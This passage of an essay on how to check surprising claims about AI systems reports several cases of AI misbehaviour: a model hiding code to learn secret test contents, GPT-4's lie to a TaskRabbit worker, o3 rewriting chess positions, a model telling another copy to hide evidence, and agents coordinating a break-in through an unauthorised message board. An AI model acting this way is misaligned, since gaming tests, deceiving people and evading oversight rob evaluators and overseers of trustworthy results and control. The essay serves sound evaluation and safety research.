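Contamination therefore raises scores while faulty tests lower them, and a single score does not show which effect is larger. Someone who looks only for reasons to reduce a surprising score will miss mistakes like the one Apple made when it marked every answer to an impossible puzzle as wrong. A tester can detect contamination by comparing a model's score on published questions with its score on equally difficult new ones. To find faulty tests, someone has to read the answers they rejected.

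### Leakage

Leakage can make a model look accurate even if none of the test questions were in its training data. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have collected cases of leakage from many sciences, describe a model that predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared.

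Their 2023 survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. A later version, which they keep online, counts 648 papers in 30 fields.

These figures show that leakage is common enough to look for whenever a model seems to predict something unusually well. They don't give the false-positive rate of reports about AI systems, because nobody knows how many papers in those fields are free of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered their cases from reviews by researchers who had found such errors, so the list is not a random sample. In most of the papers, scientists used machine learning to predict things such as illness or war, so the figures are little help in judging a report that a chatbot proved a theorem. A paper with leakage may also exaggerate a real result without being entirely wrong.

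A reader can first ask whether each input would have been available at the time of a real prediction. A researcher with access to the data can set the test cases aside before doing anything else, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls.

### Cheating on the score

A system can also exploit a weakness in the test, as Sakana's did when it skipped the check on its kernels. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

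The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

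METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A headline could truthfully report either 11 or 270 hours from this evaluation, so readers need to know the counting rule as well as the number. Cheating is hard to detect from a score alone, so testers have to read the records of successful attempts, close any loophole they find and run the task again.

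### Selecting the best result

In *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978), the statistician and professional magician Persi Diaconis describes a card feat he watched a young man called B.D. perform at Harvard in 1972. Two onlookers named the ace of spades and the three of hearts. Others turned over cards from a red pack and a blue pack, a pair at a time, until the three of hearts appeared from the red pack. B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card further down the blue pack was also the three of hearts.

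B.D. had not said in advance what would count as a success. The audience would have been just as amazed if both threes of hearts had turned up together, or if the match had come at the fifteenth card. Diaconis calculated that the chance of some such coincidence was more than one in eight. B.D. tried many feats over several hours, and the audience forgave his failures. (He also cheated. Diaconis saw him glance at the bottom card of the pack and use it later.)

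If twenty independent results each have a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. Similarly, a model that solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts will usually solve it at least once if it tries twenty times. If its developer publishes only the successful attempt, readers may think the model can solve the problem reliably.

### Bem's precognition experiments

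In 2011 Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. Eight gave statistically significant results. In Experiment 1, 100 people looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position after each guess. When the picture was erotic, participants guessed correctly in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.07%), compared with the 780 expected by chance. They did no better than chance with other kinds of picture.

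Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objected that Bem had presented exploratory analyses as confirmatory tests. Researchers may search their data for an interesting pattern, but they need new data to test it. Experiment 1 had included erotic, romantic, neutral, positive and negative pictures. If only the positive pictures had given a high score, Bem might have told a story about those instead. In Experiment 5, he analysed men and women separately, although he wrote that earlier research had found no systematic difference between them.

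Scientific American's *Extrasensory Pornception* (2011) reports further objections by the psychologist Ray Hyman. Bem had shown the first 40 participants in Experiment 1 equal numbers of erotic, neutral and negative pictures, and then changed the mixture for everyone else. He had also run Experiment 5 before Experiment 1.

Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed ten of Bem's main tests by calculating a Bayes factor for each, which is a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible sizes of a precognition effect. On a common scale, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence and one between 3 and 10 is "substantial". One test gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave only anecdotal evidence either way. For the erotic pictures in Experiment 1, the ratio was about 1.6 in favour of precognition.

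Bem and two statisticians replied that the reanalysis assumed much larger effects than anyone expected from psi, which made small effects look like no effect. Judging the tests one at a time can also understate the evidence, since several weak results in the same direction can add up. These are reasonable objections to the ratios, but they do not answer the complaint about exploration, because a better calculation cannot show how many other patterns Bem would have accepted as a success.

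New experiments could avoid that problem. *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a later critique of Bem's work, describes seven studies that Galak and colleagues published in 2012, with 3,289 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. When Galak's team compared results across studies, the only factor that made a significant difference was whether Bem had run the experiment.

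### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, report a much larger repetition of Bem's Experiment 1. Price had wanted hostile witnesses to supervise a test of ESP. In this project, a panel of 29 experts, 15 who thought Bem's results showed ESP and 14 who did not, agreed on the procedure before the main study began.

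Kekecs and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their hypothesis, methods and rule for stopping before they collected the data. The software sent each result straight to a public website. The researchers could not drop a disappointing session or change the analysis without leaving a record.

The project tested 2,115 people in ten laboratories. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, they guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, about 42 hits fewer than chance predicts. At Bem's rate, they would have had about 1,200 more hits.

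The study could have missed a very small effect. It had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51%, but if the rate was 50.2% or lower, it would probably have found strong evidence for chance. Kekecs notes in the Psi Encyclopedia article *Transparent Psi Project* that people still disagree about whether the test was definitive.

The project was meant to be a model of transparency, but an independent audit after publication also found departures from the plan. In a correction that August, Kekecs and colleagues acknowledged that a miscommunication had prevented outside auditors from checking the software in real time. The server had also overwritten its access records every few days, and experimenters had restarted at least five sessions. The audit found these faults unlikely to have affected a result at chance level. Kekecs and colleagues conceded that some would have mattered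 more if the study had found evidence for ESP, because they could have allowed tampering.

### Parapsychology as a control group

Some sceptics have suggested that parapsychology is useful as a control group for science. In a drug trial, the control group takes a pill with no active ingredient, so any improvement in that group must have another cause. Similarly, if psi does not exist, parapsychologists run experiments and calculate statistics like other scientists but have nothing to find. Any positive results must then come from chance, error, selection or fraud, and other sciences that use the same methods probably produce false results in the same ways.

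A significance test is supposed to give a false positive at most 5% of the time. Eight of Bem's nine precognition experiments succeeded. If the experiments were independent and each had a 5% error rate, eight or more would succeed by chance only about once in three billion such series. If precognition does not exist, either Bem's real false-positive rate must have been far above 5% or many failed experiments went unpublished.

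Kekecs and colleagues use the term "pure bias theory" for the idea that such faults explain all the positive findings. The theory predicts that the effect will vanish when the opportunities for bias are removed, as it did in the team's own project. They point out that one replication cannot settle the question for the whole parapsychology literature.

The comparison cannot be used as evidence against psi, because it assumes that psi does not exist. It is also only a rough guide to other fields. Parapsychologists still have to show that their subject exists, which may give them a stronger motive to find positive results, but they also adopted some safeguards early. Kekecs and colleagues note that in the 1970s the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was already using an early form of the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results are known. Nobody can therefore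 apply parapsychology's rate of false results to reports about AI. The comparison does show that a statistically significant result may mean little if the researchers were free to choose what to test and what to publish.

### Hidden human help

In 2023 many people heard that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The model had supposedly deceived the worker by claiming to be blind.

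*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. Most versions of the story leave out both facts. The prompts and transcript are not public, so nobody outside can tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

The model may still have written the lie, which would be interesting, but it did not devise the plan in the popular story and could not have carried out the actions alone. Readers should be suspicious when a report omits who performed each step, or when the system lacks a tool the task requires. The best check is to obtain a complete record of what people contributed, then repeat the run without human intervention.

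### A true result with the wrong description

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that he could not solve. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that records which of them are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

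Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

The model had usefully found papers that a specialist had missed. The mistake was to describe this as solving the problems. Rerunning GPT-5 would not have exposed the error, because it could have found the same papers again. The right check was to ask for the proofs and find out who had written them.

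A year later, in September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget to attempt 68 open problems, and the model solved two of them. After the embarrassment over GPT-5, people could easily have dismissed any claim that a model had solved an open problem. That episode was a reason to check whether the two problems were really open, but it was not evidence that they had already been solved, or of what a newer model could do.

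Unlike Weil's announcement, Epoch's result includes the number of problems attempted. Astra failed on 66 problems, so its success rate was about 3% with that budget. This rate is too low to rely on the model to solve a particular problem, but two correct new solutions would refute the claim that it cannot solve any.

### Lessons from ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research groups tried to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took the phrase as proof that she could combine words to express a new idea.

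Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began his own project with similar hopes. He recorded his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim asked for an orange over and over. A simpler explanation was that he had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

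Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare Nim's trainers with the people who questioned Clever Hans. (They attribute Hans's success to his trainer's breathing, but Pfungst had found that breathing made no difference.) They argue that studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not want, have repeated some of the mistakes of ape-language research. They propose four standards:

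- Researchers should not base strong claims on anecdotes alone. A striking example should come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.
- Experiments should have suitable controls. Some studies put a model under two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down, and report that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as two instructions about which dessert to recommend.
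- Researchers should define what they are testing. If they instruct a model to give wrong answers and it does so, the result may show only that it follows instructions.
- Researchers should be careful with words such as "pretend" and "intend". To show deception, they need evidence that the model gave false information while it had an accurate representation of the truth.

A study of models playing chess against a strong program shows how a loose definition of hacking can produce false reports. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the chess researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and some of those may just have been bad moves.

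Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that a single example is enough when the danger is serious. They answer that without repeated tests nobody can distinguish a tendency from an accident. Repeated tests are needed to establish how often a behaviour occurs, but one example is enough to show that it can occur. Another objection is that AI improves much faster than apes do, so careful studies may come too late. They grant that the comparison with apes fails here, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish preliminary results.

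They also reject the suggestion that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the consequences of scheming could be catastrophic. In their view, the importance of a danger should not affect how researchers judge whether it exists. Someone can follow this advice and still take precautions against an unproven danger.

Some later evidence avoids one of their main criticisms, that researchers had written elaborate stories that invited misconduct. According to METR in 2026, OpenAI monitored its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A reader would still want to know how often this happened and what instructions the model had been given.

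### Matching the check to the explanation

| Ordinary explanation | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended cues | The system succeeds only when someone present knows the answer | Use a questioner who does not know the answers, or fix every message in advance |
| Contamination | Scores are much higher on published questions than on new ones of similar difficulty | Write new questions after the model's training has ended and keep them private |
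| Leakage | Accuracy is surprisingly high, or an input would not be available in real use | Separate the test data first, remove suspect inputs and train the model again |
| Cheating on the score | The system passes without doing the work, or reads hidden files | Read the records of successful attempts, close the loophole and repeat the test |
| Faulty scoring | Good answers fail, or some questions have no valid answer | Have experts review both rejected and accepted answers |
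| Selection of the best run | The report omits the number of attempts or failures | Fix the number of attempts and the measure of success in advance, then publish every result |
| Hidden human help | The report does not state who performed each step | Examine the full record and repeat the task without human intervention |
| A true result wrongly described | The headline claims more than the evidence, or depends on a word such as "unsolved" | Compare the headline with the original output and ask a specialist what was already known |

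## Surprising results that survived their checks

Since 2021, researchers have run the right checks on several surprising results about AI systems and found no fault, although the claim that survived was usually narrower than the first headlines.

### Race from medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that ordinary image-recognition programs could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray almost perfectly. Radiologists cannot do this, and they know of no reliable sign of race in medical images. An earlier program for reading knee X-rays had also failed to identify race. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author.

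The team trained the programs on chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race, and tested them on other patients. It measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a program gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The main program scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on three large collections of X-rays.

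A program can do well by learning one hospital's habits, such as which scanner staff use for which patients. The team therefore tested each program on X-rays from the other collections, and the programs still scored 0.96 to 0.98.

The team next tested whether physical differences between the groups could explain the result. A model given only a patient's body mass index scored 0.55, and one given only the diagnoses scored 0.61 at best. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave 0.61. None of these differences could produce a score of 0.97. Bone density also differs between Black and white patients on average, so the team dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, and retrained the programs. The retrained programs still scored 0.94 to 0.96.

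The team then damaged the images. When it filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture, its own radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, but the programs still worked. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the programs did better than chance. Heavier damage lowered their accuracy, with added noise cutting the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80 and blurring cutting it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Blacking out any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference, so the information was not confined to one part of the image.

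Banerjee and colleagues never found out what the programs were using to predict race. They conceded that many weak clues that fail alone might work together. In 2024 William Lotter found that technical details of how staff take and process an X-ray influence the programs' predictions, and that this partly reflects biases in the original collections. Some of the performance may therefore come from a kind of leakage. The observation still holds, but this weakens the interpretation that the programs detect a racial difference in the body itself.

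The medical concern is the same whatever the source of the clue. The team took a program trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict patients' race from its internal activity. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients. Like any probe, it cannot show whether the program uses the information in a diagnosis.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a liking for owls to another through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. The experiment has five steps:

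1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, which means giving it some further training on them. The student starts as a copy of the same original model and never sees the instruction about owls.
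5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. One student trained on these lists named cats 87% of the time, while another, trained on the same lists by a different method, did so 3% of the time.

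This looks a lot like a telepathy claim, with a sender, a receiver, and a message in which nobody can find the content. But the instruction about owls can affect which numbers the teacher writes, so the lists can carry information about it to the student. The result is therefore consistent with the principle that no system can recover information that never reached it. The puzzle is how the student can use the information when nobody has taught it a code.

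Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the result less mysterious. Let θ₀ stand for the internal settings that the teacher and student share at the start. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that lowers L, a measure of how far it falls short of loving owls. Its settings change by

Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀)

where ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest and ε is a small positive number. The student now takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Let J describe how those outputs respond to small changes in the settings, and let α be the size of the student's step. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its settings change by approximately

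Δ_S ≈ αJᵀJΔ_T

and so

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Since moving in the teacher's direction lowers L, the student's step also lowers L or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A model uses the same settings to continue lists of numbers and to talk about animals, so adjusting them to match the teacher on one task also moves the model towards the teacher on the other.

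The proof holds only if the models share a starting point, because the same adjustment would do something else in a different model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass through numbers between models with different starting points. This is good evidence against the most obvious ordinary explanation, that the filter missed some hint about owls. A meaningful hint, such as a number that people associate with owls, should have worked on any model that knew the association. Feng and colleagues later found some transfer between different models, but it was weak.

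The theorem covers only a teacher whose settings have changed and a student that takes a single small step. In the experiment, the owl-loving teacher had just received an instruction, and its student trained on thousands of filtered lists. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, came closer to showing what passes between the models. They added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers, instead of giving it an instruction. After training, the student's own activity had shifted in the direction of that pattern, mostly in the layers where they had added it to the teacher. They also trained a new vector on the numbers alone. It closely resembled the original, and it led the model to produce text from which another model could describe the hidden preference.

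The effect is real, but it appears only under some conditions. Morgulis and Hewitt got clear transfer in only one of four models when they used instructions instead of steering vectors. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it leaves the original settings alone and trains a small add-on. They found that the preference disappeared when they trained all the settings, and that it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 13% when they removed the introduction.

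Feng and colleagues traced the first part of this argument to a choice in the experiment. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons worked best. Training all of a student's settings on 500,000 lists also passed on the preference. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, but the finding that the surrounding text matters still stands. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the result to models that process pictures, and again finds that more data strengthens the effect.

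Researchers found a mechanism for this effect within months, but parapsychologists have not found one for telepathy. The researchers had both the sender and the receiver on their own computers, so they could copy them, change one thing at a time and inspect the internal activity of each. The effect vanished when Simon Schrodi and colleagues excluded from training the numbers at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. More data also made the effect larger, whereas Bem's precognition effect disappeared in the much larger Transparent Psi Project.

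### Bad code and bad character

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers praised violence or proposed that AI should rule over people. They called this emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" for a model that gives answers expressing harmful aims or encouraging harmful or illegal acts.

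The training examples didn't mention violence or power, so a reader could reasonably have expected the model to learn only to write bad code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an unsigned blog post, mentions a preregistered survey of AI safety experts. Anna Soligo and colleagues, who later studied the effect, report that the experts failed to predict it. A forecast of this kind is better evidence of surprise than reactions afterwards. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of the discoverers writes that most people agree the result is very surprising, and that the team was "very lucky" to find it.

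The best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The selection more than tripled the rate, but the effect also appeared without it.

Betley's team used two main controls. They trained one model on secure code to test whether any further training on code would have the same effect. They trained another on insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose, to test whether the insecure code itself was responsible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither control produced the effect. Betley's team therefore thought the apparent intention behind the code mattered, since it is wrong to secretly give people insecure code but not to write it for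 a class.

OpenAI reproduced the result by June 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reused most of the original questions but generated their own answers for training and used a stricter grader, so some possible errors in the first experiment would not have affected theirs. They also trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

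Wang and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. They also reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, a model first learns from human writing what bad characters are like, and training on bad answers then makes it behave like one.

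In other tests, the effect was far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training, so when they stopped early, the models had usually learned almost all of the coding task without becoming misaligned. Their test was strict in one respect, because they counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

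The second control has not held up as well. In a table in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on the "educational" code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8% of the time, compared with about 2% to 5% for models trained on insecure code without the educational justification. Altmeyer and colleagues fine-tuned models on unusual tastes in art and on crude jokes about bodily functions, neither of which is malicious, and got rates of 5.9% and 4.5%. These results cast doubt on the idea that a model has to detect bad intentions in its training data to become misaligned. They are less of a problem for higher rates, such as the 27% to 35% in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) for models trained on medical, financial and sports data.

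Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that any single rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and may count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment that a few good examples seemed to cure almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on a difference in the length of the answers. The basic observation has held up in several laboratories, but a rate from one model may not apply to another.

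### Asking a model about an inserted thought

A chatbot's remarks about its own thoughts are poor evidence, because it could be imitating the human descriptions of thoughts it was trained on. Some critics argue that a program that predicts the next word cannot examine itself at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment, first published in 2025, that tests such remarks against something the experimenter knows.

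Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" followed by a certain word, and subtracted the average activity for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for that word's concept. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activity, inserted the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement about order, the model could have noticed that it was writing about the concept and inferred that the thought had been inserted.

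With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best insertion strength and layer. When Lindsey inserted nothing, neither this model nor any other publicly released Claude model reported a thought in 100 trials. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The 20% may also be a little high, since Lindsey searched for the best settings.

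One ordinary explanation is that the inserted pattern makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by inserting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. Another explanation is that the pattern makes the model more likely to talk about oceans, and claiming to have noticed a thought gives it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It still reported the inserted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

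Other results support a more modest reading. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. Some random patterns also led it to report an inserted thought, and the words it then named had no obvious connection to anything. A sceptic can reasonably suggest that the model crudely detects unusual activity and that, separately, a strong concept influences what it says next. Lindsey thinks the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), scores noticing a thought separately from naming it, which makes this explanation easier to test.

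The experiment refutes the claim that a language model's reports about itself can never depend on its internal state. It gives no reason to trust such reports in general, because the model failed about four times out of five under the best conditions. In one trial, Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, and the model denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". He also warns that even the successful answers contain uncheckable details about how the thought felt, and he does not claim that the model is conscious.

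### Outside confirmation in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model's skill at breaking into computer systems made it too dangerous for general release. Such a warning is also good advertising, so readers could explain it as marketing. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes disagreement about the model and a wish among governments for independent verification.

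The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had run similar tests since 2023 and could compare the new model with older ones on the same tasks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

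With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no security monitoring. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the test as independent support for Anthropic's claims. The journalist Tom Quinn emphasised that the institute could not say whether the model threatened well-defended systems. Both were right, because the model had succeeded in some attempts, but nobody had tested it on the harder task of attacking a well-defended system.

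A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck with so few attempts. Completing the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

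The other confirmed result involved behaviour nobody had asked for. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment intended to keep it away from other systems. A reader who knew this could have concluded that the agents had no way to work together.

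Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents coordinated the attack over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, which has the same title, puts the number of agents using the board at about 1,200. The attack surprised even one of the investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows.

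Properly isolated agents cannot coordinate, but the objection based on the sandboxes depended on the isolation having worked, which was the point in question.

The investigation's independence is disputed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while still taking credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access US authorities have after a plane crash. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The restrictions are a reason to be cautious in drawing conclusions about the agents' motives and about anything the investigators could not see. But they are a weak reason to doubt that the attack took place, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing it.

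### What convinced people, and how long it took

Few doubters leave a record of the day they changed their minds. It is easier to date the first strong evidence against an ordinary explanation, or the first confirmation from outside the original team:

| Result | Main evidence | Time after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Race from medical images | Tests on X-rays from other hospitals | None, since the first paper included them |
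| Subliminal learning | Failure between unrelated models, and a theorem | None for either, with outside repetitions the same year |
| Emergent misalignment | OpenAI's repetition with new training data | About four months |
| Reports of inserted thoughts | Trials with nothing inserted, and unrelated questions | None, but both came from Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The AI Security Institute's own test | About a week |
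| Hugging Face attack | Inspection of OpenAI's records by outsiders | About six weeks after the attack |

Researchers took longer to explain these results than to confirm them. Three years passed before Lotter identified some of the clues to race in X-rays, and researchers still disagree about why training a model on bad code changes its other answers. A reader who refused to accept any of these results until someone explained it would have rejected true observations for months or years.

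An outside test most increases the odds that a surprising result is correct when it does not share the first team's errors, and these tests differed in how independent they were. The institute ran its own simulations, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for access.

None of these results broke a law of physics or contradicted a theorem. Doubters had never seen anything similar and knew of no way the results could happen, like Hume's prince when he heard about frost. That justified a low prior, but not nearly as low as the prior for a faster-than-light neutrino, so a few well-designed experiments could overcome it.

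This section includes only reports that held up, so it can't be used to estimate how often surprising reports turn out to be true. How thoroughly a result can be checked depends on who can repeat the work. Anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune an open model on lists of numbers, and many teams did. The experiment with inserted thoughts requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can try it on open models but need Anthropic's help to repeat it on Claude.

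## Deciding whether to dismiss, check or accept

### When a check pays

Testing the theoretical ground and estimating the chance of error leaves a reader with a probability. Whether to look further also depends on what is at stake and what looking would cost. A simple rule combines the three. Examine a report when

p × V > C

where p is the probability that the report is true, given what the reader knows so far, V is the value of knowing that it is true, and C is the cost of the check.

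Suppose a shipping company hears that an AI system has designed a hull coating that cuts a ship's fuel use by a fifth. Its engineers think the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Confirming the report would be worth $10 million to the company, and a laboratory test costs $5,000. The expected value of the test is 1/1,000 × $10 million, or $10,000, so the company should pay for it, even though the coating will almost certainly fail. A smaller company with $1 million at stake should not, even if it agrees completely about the evidence, because the same test is worth only $1,000 to it.

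The smaller company could begin with a cheaper check. Suppose it costs $50 for an engineer to request the original measurements, and that this exposes 95% of false reports without rejecting any true ones. If the report passes, the probability that it is true rises to about 2%, and the laboratory test is then worth nearly $20,000. Only about 5% of reports get that far, so the two-stage check costs about $305 on average, well under $1,000.

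V counts only if the result of the check could change what the reader does. The estimate of V also has to be based on evidence, since a promoter can make any check look worthwhile by promising a bigger benefit. A check that can be wrong is worth less. If the $5,000 test would recognise a good coating only half the time, the larger company would just break even.

Someone who would otherwise accept the report risks relying on a false claim. They can weigh the time and money needed to check it against the probability that it is false multiplied by the loss from relying on it if it is.

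### Three things people call dismissal

Someone who "dismisses" a report may be declining to spend time on it, denying that the data are as reported, or accepting the data but expecting an ordinary explanation. Strictly speaking, only declining to spend time on it is dismissal, and only if the person then treats the report as false.

People who decline to check a report are judging only whether it is worth their time, so they should not tell others that they have found a fault in it. They can say in advance what would make it worth checking, such as confirmation by someone outside the company.

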